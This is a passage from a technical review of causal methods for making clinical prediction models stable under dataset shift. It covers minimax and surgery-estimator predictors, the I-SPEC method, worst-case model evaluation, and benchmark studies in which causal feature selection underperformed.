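The level 2 predictor in effect assumes a = 1/2, so it gives a probability of 1/3. For a predictor that gives probability q when Z is 1, the expected Brier score is

(a/2)(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q².

With q = 1/3 this comes to (1 + a)/9, which ranges from 0.111 to 0.222. The level 2 prediction is stable, but its error can still double from one environment to another. The constant error in the 2019 analysis came from the linear equations.

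The minimax predictor uses the q for which the score does not depend on a. That q satisfies (1 − q)²/2 = q², which gives q = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and a score of 0.172 in every environment. It is the right prediction for the hardest environment, where a is about 0.586. The hardest environment has a below 2/3, even though cases with Z = 1 are a coin toss at 2/3, because raising a also produces more cases with Z = 0, which are easy.

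The table adds an ordinary model trained where a is 0.9, and the base rate, which is the only stable level 1 prediction here.

| Predictor | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, trained at a = 0.9 | 0.669 | 0.343 | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Level 1 (base rate) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Level 2 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.211 | 0.222 |
| Level 3 (minimax) | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.172 |

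Level 2 beats the minimax predictor when *a* is below about 0.54, and is slightly better on average if all values of *a* are equally likely (0.167 against 0.172). The ordinary model beats both when *a* is above about 0.76, but can do far worse than either when *a* is low. A developer who cares only about the worst case should choose the minimax predictor. One who expects *a* to be low should choose level 2, although it offers a weaker guarantee.

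Van Ommen (2019) did the original calculation in *Robust Causal Domain Adaptation in a Simple Diagnostic Setting*, following up a suggestion in the first draft of the surgery estimator paper. Van Ommen also shows that the minimax probability depends on the measure of error. Under log loss, which penalises confident mistakes without limit, it is about 0.382 instead of 0.414. A developer therefore has to decide which errors matter before training a minimax model. The 2022 theorem leaves out log loss because it is unbounded, but a minimax solution still exists in this example.

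### Training for the worst case

Nobody can solve a realistic medical problem by hand in this way, so Subbaswamy and colleagues propose an algorithm that reweights the training data. Suppose the shifting mechanism is a hospital's policy for ordering a blood test. The algorithm posits a new policy and gives each patient a weight:

weight = P(what happened to this patient under the new policy) / P(the same under the old policy).

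If the old policy tested a certain kind of patient 20% of the time and the new one would test them 60% of the time, each tested patient of that kind gets a weight of 3 (60% / 20%) and each untested one gets a weight of 0.5 (40% / 80%). The weighted records resemble those of a hospital that differs only in its test-ordering policy.

The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase the model's weighted error and the model to reduce that error. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the model's parameters, averaged over all steps.

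Reweighting can only change how often a kind of patient appears, so it doesn't work if the new policy would test kinds of patient that the training hospital never tested. The basic version also assumes no unobserved confounders, though an appendix extends it to some graphs that have them. Subbaswamy and colleagues call the algorithm a starting point, because procedures that optimize in two directions at once may not settle on a solution. In their experiment, the results were quite sensitive to the step size.

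### The sepsis experiment

That experiment used records of 278,947 emergency encounters over four years at one hospital at the authors' own institution. The models predicted sepsis from age, gender, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and the level of lactate in the blood. Lactate was missing for 89% of encounters, and having a measurement was itself a sign of sepsis, because doctors often order the test when they suspect it. The paper gives the prevalence of sepsis as 2.3% in the main text and 2.1% in the appendix, but this hardly affects the comparison, since all the models used the same data.

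The authors posited a causal graph in which sepsis and demographics influence whether a doctor orders the test, and marked the edge from sepsis to the order as unstable. They then compared four logistic regression models:

- The unstable model used every feature, including whether anyone had ordered the test.
- The level 1 model left out lactate and the order.
- The level 2 model, a version of the surgery estimator, gave each patient a weight of one divided by the probability of the ordering decision that patient received. This removes the link between sepsis and testing.
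- The level 3 model used the minimax algorithm with the Brier score.

The team reweighted the test data to imitate other hospitals. For the edge shift, they replaced the coefficient of sepsis in the ordering policy with each of 100 values between −6 and 8. For the mechanism shift, they sampled 1,000 policies in which every coefficient differed.

The unstable model did worse than all three stable models once the link between sepsis and testing became weak or reversed. Under the Brier score, level 3 had the lowest worst-case error, though only slightly lower than level 2's, and its error hardly changed from one simulated hospital to the next. Unlike level 3, level 2 improved at hospitals that tested septic patients more readily than other patients. Under log loss, level 3 was worse than level 2 throughout, which fits the theory because the algorithm had trained the level 3 model for a different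 loss.

Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that level 2 might be better on average for these data. In a 2022 workshop talk, *A Causal Graphical Framework for Understanding Stability to Dataset Shifts*, Subbaswamy also used a healthcare example to present the conflict between worst-case and average performance.

The experiment is good evidence that the methods behave as predicted when the graph is right, but it can't confirm the graph itself, because the team used the same graph to build the stable models and to simulate the shifts. A real second hospital would probably also differ in its patients, equipment and way of recording sepsis. The records ended before the onset of sepsis for septic patients and at discharge for the others, but a bedside alert has to work without knowing which group a patient belongs to.

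### Tests of the surgery estimator

*Preventing Failures* had already tested the level 2 method in 2019. Its simulations used linear equations for the lung cancer example and left smoking out of the data. The influence of smoking on aspirin use varied between environments in one set of simulations, and its influence on lung cancer varied in the other. In the second set, no choice of features gave a stable prediction. The paper compared the surgery estimator with ordinary regression and with causal transfer learning, a method that searches several datasets for a stable set of features.

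Ordinary regression had the lowest error near the training environments, but its error grew quickly farther away, while the surgery estimator's error stayed almost flat. Causal transfer learning often failed to find the stable solution even when one existed. In the aspirin simulations, it kept all the features in 70% of 500 runs, which made it equivalent to ordinary regression in those runs.

The size of the simulated shifts favoured the stable method. The training environments drew the varying coefficient from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so it was rarely below -3 or above 3. In the test environments, it went up to 100 in the aspirin simulations and up to 10 in the others. The simulations confirm that the method withstands very large shifts, but they give little evidence of how often a shift would be large enough to justify the loss of accuracy.

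The paper's real data were non-medical, consisting of 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals over two years, with the weather as the features. The authors trained each method on three seasons of a year and tested it on the fourth. They also included anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a chosen size. The table shows each method's mean squared error in predicting the square root of the number of rentals.

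| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Causal transfer learning | Surgery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
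| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight cases, and the paper calls its performance competitive. It did clearly worse than ordinary regression in two cases (36.1 against 32.5, and 54.8 against 47.7). The 54.8 is the highest error in the table, even though the method is meant to prevent bad failures. Its average error across the eight cases was 34.7, against 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. The paper says that the surgery estimator tends to win in seasons 3 and 4, where ordinary regression does badly, but it wins in only three of those four cases.

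These results do not refute the theory, because the authors did not know the true causal graph and fitted linear equations to one they had guessed. Their graph allowed the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind to change with the season, but not the way people respond to the weather. If a mild day brings out more cyclists in spring than in autumn, the mechanism that generates the target has shifted and the guarantee no longer applies.

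In the October 2019 draft, Subbaswamy and colleagues returned to the bicycle data with random forests, a flexible non-linear method. They trained on one season at a time and compared a model using all the weather features with a stable one using only humidity and wind speed. In the training season, the median error was 37 for the full model and 41 for the stable one. In the other seasons, the full model's error was still lower on average, at 51 against 58, but its errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model. The team had used data from all four seasons to help choose the two stable features, which a developer preparing for an unseen environment could not do.

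## Does the approach work in practice, and how has it been received?

The guarantees for stable models hold only if the developer has drawn the causal graph correctly. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, call this a primary challenge in applying their methods, because specifying every arrow and its direction from prior knowledge is very difficult in a large medical problem.

Whether a prediction counts as stable can depend on the direction of a single arrow in the causal graph. Physical inactivity raises the risk of diabetes, but people who learn that they have diabetes may also start exercising. Suppose exercise habits differ between two regions. If exercise influences diabetes and not the reverse, the risk at a given level of exercise is the same in both regions, and a model can safely use it. If diabetes influences exercise through medical advice that differs between the regions,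 that risk can differ too, so the prediction is unstable. Both graphs fit records of these two variables from one region equally well, so a developer can't tell from those records alone which graph is correct.

Leaving out an arrow can do as much damage. In the X-ray example, recording the department made the prediction safe, with a risk of 0.73 for the intensive care patient at both hospitals. Suppose that technicians in intensive care at hospital A also respond to how ill the patient looks, and use the style for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of the others, while those at B ignore the patient's condition. The risk is then 0.80 at A and 0.73 at B. A developer who had left out the arrow from pneumonia to style would have wrongly declared the prediction stable.

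### Learning part of the graph from data

Subbaswamy and Saria address this problem with I-SPEC. The developer pools records from several hospitals and adds the hospital as a variable that no other variable can cause. An existing algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference), then tests which variables are independent given others. It produces a partial graph, which leaves the end of an arrow undecided wherever the tests allow more than one answer. The developer checks which mechanisms the hospital may influence and chooses the shifts to guard against. I-SPEC then searches for predictors that are stable and identifiable in every full graph the partial one allows, and keeps the one with the lowest validation error.

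The search finds every stable prediction that comparable feature-selection methods find, along with some level 2 predictions that those methods cannot express. It assumes that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies, which is false if two influences cancel each other out.

Subbaswamy and Saria tested the method on the records of 24,787 intensive care patients at three hospitals in one network. The models predicted death from 17 features, such as age, heart rate and chronic disease. They added an artificial eighteenth feature, the time of day of laboratory tests, and deliberately made it misleading. Deaths were associated with morning tests at hospital 1 and night tests at hospital 3, but had no link to test time at hospital 2.

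According to the partial graph, 12 mechanisms might differ between the hospitals. The authors chose to guard against shifts in two of them, test time and type of admission. They compared the resulting model with an ordinary one and with a conservative one that guarded against shifts in all 12. All three were logistic regressions trained at hospital 1. The table gives their median AUC over 100 random splits of the data.

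| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (all features) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Conservative (12 shifts) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| I-SPEC (2 shifts) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

I-SPEC lost 0.05 at the training hospital and gained 0.01 and 0.02 at the other two, which are small gains for a shift that Subbaswamy and Saria had introduced themselves. They had also learned the graph from all three hospitals, so hospitals 2 and 3 were not truly unseen. They did not compare I-SPEC with an ordinary model that omits test time and admission type, which a cautious developer might have dropped without any graph, so it is unclear how much the graph contributed.

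The stable models ranked patients more consistently than the ordinary model. The researchers trained each kind of model at two different hospitals and applied both versions to the same patients. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.82 for the ordinary model, 0.86 for I-SPEC and 0.90 for the conservative model. The lowest correlation for the ordinary model was 0.34.

The conservative model's low scores show that guarding against every difference between hospitals can make predictions worse. Some features that vary between hospitals still affect the outcome. One hospital may have older patients than another, for example, and older patients are more likely to die at both. A method that forced predictions to be independent of age would discard a real risk factor. The stability rule doesn't require this, because the risk of death at a given age can stay the same while the age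 distribution changes.

Subbaswamy and Saria give a different reason for leaving physiological variables such as bicarbonate unprotected. They argue that differences in treatment between hospitals are clinically meaningful, so predictions should reflect them. This seems mistaken, because a model trained at hospital 1 cannot learn that hospital 2 treats patients differently and will keep applying hospital 1's relationship between bicarbonate and death. A better reason for leaving these variables unprotected is that the conservative model lost accuracy.

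### Checking a finished model

Hospitals and regulators often have to judge a model that others built. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) describes a way to do this without a second dataset or a full causal graph. The user names the variables whose mechanism may change, such as test orders, and those whose distribution must stay fixed, such as demographics and disease status. The method then searches the existing records for the group of patients on which the model performs worst.

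Write W for what may change, Z for what stays fixed, μ(W, Z) for the model's average loss on patients with those values, and h(W, Z) for the share of such patients that the group includes. For a group that makes up a proportion p of all patients, the worst-case loss is

max over h of E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)] / p, subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = p.

The constraint requires the same proportion of every kind of patient, so only the clinicians' decisions can differ. In an invented example, doctors test 20% of one kind of patient, and the model makes more errors on the tested patients. The worst 40% then consists of all the tested patients and an equal number of untested ones, which simulates a hospital that tests half of these patients. A smaller proportion p allows a larger shift but leaves fewer patients, which makes the estimate noisier.

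Like the reweighting in the 2022 paper, the method cannot evaluate situations that the records do not contain. It also needs some causal knowledge, because the result describes a change of policy only if Z includes enough of the common causes of the decision and its consequences.

Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their estimate against a naturally occurring shift. They used the emergency records from the 2022 sepsis experiment and records from a second hospital in the same network, which had similar patients but tested 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first hospital. In the first hospital's data, the worst-case group with a 23% testing rate contained 39% of the patients. The model's estimated accuracy for this group roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but it comes from one model and one pair of hospitals.

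The same experiment gives weaker support for stable models. A random forest built with the surgery estimator held up better than an ordinary one as the simulated shift grew, but the difference was statistically significant only for groups of 10% of patients or fewer. Doubling the testing rate hardly hurt the ordinary model, and the authors conclude that it was safe under a wide range of testing patterns. However, high accuracy is easy to achieve here because only 2.1% of the encounters involved sepsis, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been right 97.9% of the time.

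The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical AI, funded this work with a $97,144 award. The authors suggest that FDA reviewers could use the method to write warning labels for models. They note that the funding is not an endorsement.

### Sixteen tasks where causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt, who are outside the group, ran a much larger test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and other fields, each with data from more than one domain (their word for an environment). They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the target and are unlikely to be influenced by it. A wider "arguably causal" set also includes features whose causal role is plausible but uncertain. Five tasks also had "anti-causal"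 features, which are effects of the target. The main comparison involved about 42,000 models, which they selected by accuracy in the original domain and then tested in a new one.

In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome every time. Restricting models to causal features did not make their accuracy more stable across domains either, and in seven tasks accuracy dropped significantly less for models with all features.

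In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups, and four of the 25 features counted as causal. The plotted accuracies for the new domain run from roughly 82.5% to 83.5%, so the choice of features made little practical difference. Another task was to predict deaths in intensive care for patients insured by Medicare, using models trained on patients with other insurance. The plotted accuracies for this task run from roughly 87% to 89%. Only five of the 7,491 features (age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight) counted as causal, and, as one would expect, these predict death less well than thousands of measurements of the patient's condition.

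Nastl and Hardt tested the rule that a model should use only causes of the target. Subbaswamy and Saria's rule also admits some effects of the target, such as stable symptoms. In all five tasks that included effects of the target, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt cite the surgery estimator but did not run it, and they did not mark unstable edges on a graph for each task. On eight tasks, they ran invariant risk minimization and four other causal methods that learn from several datasets. None did better than a standard model using the arguably causal features.

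The results are still awkward for anyone who recommends stable models by default. The models with all features could learn unstable patterns, but they never lost the lead. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task, and none significantly beat the full set, apart from a few in a task about schoolwork. Five hundred is a tiny fraction of the possible subsets of 40 features, and a level 2 prediction need not correspond to any subset. But if harmful shifts were common in these data, more of the subsets would probably have beaten the full set.

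The choice of domains may explain part of this. Dividing patients by race, insurance or, in the hypertension task, body mass index separates groups of people but does not isolate a change in how clinicians test or treat them, which is the kind of shift that most concerned Subbaswamy and Saria. The study also measured accuracy, so a risk estimate could be badly wrong without affecting the score, as long as it stayed on the same side of the decision threshold.

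Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in this kind of data. They credit the 2022 paper and the work on anchor regression with pointing out that, under mild shifts, the best achievable error can be much lower than a causal predictor's. They also argue that supporters of causal methods bear the burden of proof and should produce real datasets where these methods succeed.

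They suggest looking at the pneumonia case and at a set of intensive care records that spans a change of information system in 2008. Models remained surprisingly robust through that change when experts had grouped the inputs into clinical concepts, while models trained on the raw data did not. Nastl and Hardt would count this as support for causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. But the grouping mainly combined different records of the same bodily quantity, which a careful database manager could do without a causal graph.

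Nastl and Hardt's results also bear on I-SPEC, which relies on the FCI algorithm. FCI identified causes of the target in only one of 14 tasks. I-SPEC can work without many such causes (in the hospital data, age was the only one), but this is a poor record for a method of recovering a graph. A related algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt think the influence runs the other way, and getting the direction wrong can reverse a judgment about stability.

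### Are the benchmarks a fair test?

Earlier clinical experiments, reported in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), had broadly similar results. The researchers added misleading correlations to the data. Methods designed for new environments clearly beat ordinary training only when the added correlation was extreme, and even then they fell well short of an ordinary model trained on data without that correlation.

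Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ordinary training often performs better. Developers usually cannot tell from the available datasets which features are stable, and even when they can, those features may predict poorly where the model will be used. A correct causal graph can solve the first problem but not the second.

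Another explanation is that the tests leave out the shifts that matter. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a dataset can reveal the harm of unstable patterns only if relying on them makes a model worse in the new environment. In such a dataset, the models that are most accurate in the original environment should not also be the most accurate in the new one. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited do not meet this condition. In the final version of their paper, they recommend building new benchmarks around natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

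The audit did not cover Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, but there too the models that did best in the original domain also did best in the new one. By this reasoning, the tasks are a poor test of stable models. The argument could be circular, because one could use it to dismiss any dataset on which ordinary models do well. A hospital needs to know whether its own future data will resemble the benchmarks. If the benchmarks are typical, an ordinary model will usually be good enough.

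An average may also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for groups of examples on which models that did better in the original environment did worse in the new one. Some groups made up more than half of the test data. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes one case, in which chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs). The search was designed to find such groups, so it cannot show how often a hospital would meet one by chance, but it does show that a good average is weak evidence that a model is safe for every kind of patient.

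### Use in health research and the case for local testing

Butler and colleagues name the 2020 *Biostatistics* paper as one inspiration for their own healthcare framework. Like Subbaswamy and Saria, they ask developers to map how the data arise before choosing a remedy. In their fictional opening example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitors. The right remedy is to calibrate the measurements, since reweighting the data doesn't help.

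They sort shifts into their own three categories. The first covers changes in the patient population, and the second covers changes in how hospitals select, treat and measure patients. Together these include most of Subbaswamy and Saria's clinical list. The third covers changes in what the data mean. For instance, the official criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, and COVID-19 had no diagnostic code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. The third category is a useful addition because redefining a disease changes the target itself, and the stability rule does not cover that kind of shift.

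I-SPEC, the evaluation method and the 2022 sepsis experiment all relied on stored records. None of these studies had doctors use a stable model in actual care, so they cannot show whether patients would fare better with one.

Some researchers prefer to rely on what they call recurring local validation, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test at regular intervals. This can detect shifts that nobody thought to include in a causal graph, but collecting enough cases takes time. At a sepsis rate of 2.1%, a thousand encounters contain about 21 cases, too few to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy. The two approaches are compatible, since Subbaswamy and Saria's *Biostatistics* paper also recommends monitoring and maintaining a model after its release. They differ mainly in how much protection against shift a model should have before it is first used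 on patients.

Kostin and colleagues work out when the two can be combined. They consider a developer who has plenty of data from elsewhere, a few local patients with known outcomes, and incomplete knowledge of the causal graph. In their skin cancer example, one candidate model uses only causes of the disease, while another adds a symptom that may look different in the new population. The local outcomes help the developer choose between the models.

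For linear regression, they prove that this works if the best candidate's error is lower than the others' by more than a multiple of log(number of candidates) / (number of local patients). The proof also requires enough data from elsewhere and limits on how much the features' distribution has shifted. With four candidates, the ratio is about 0.014 for 100 local patients and 0.0014 for 1,000. If the candidates' errors are closer than this, no procedure can reliably gain from choosing among them. Large shifts tend to widen the gaps between the candidates' errors, so even partial causal knowledge is most useful when a new hospital differs greatly from the old one.
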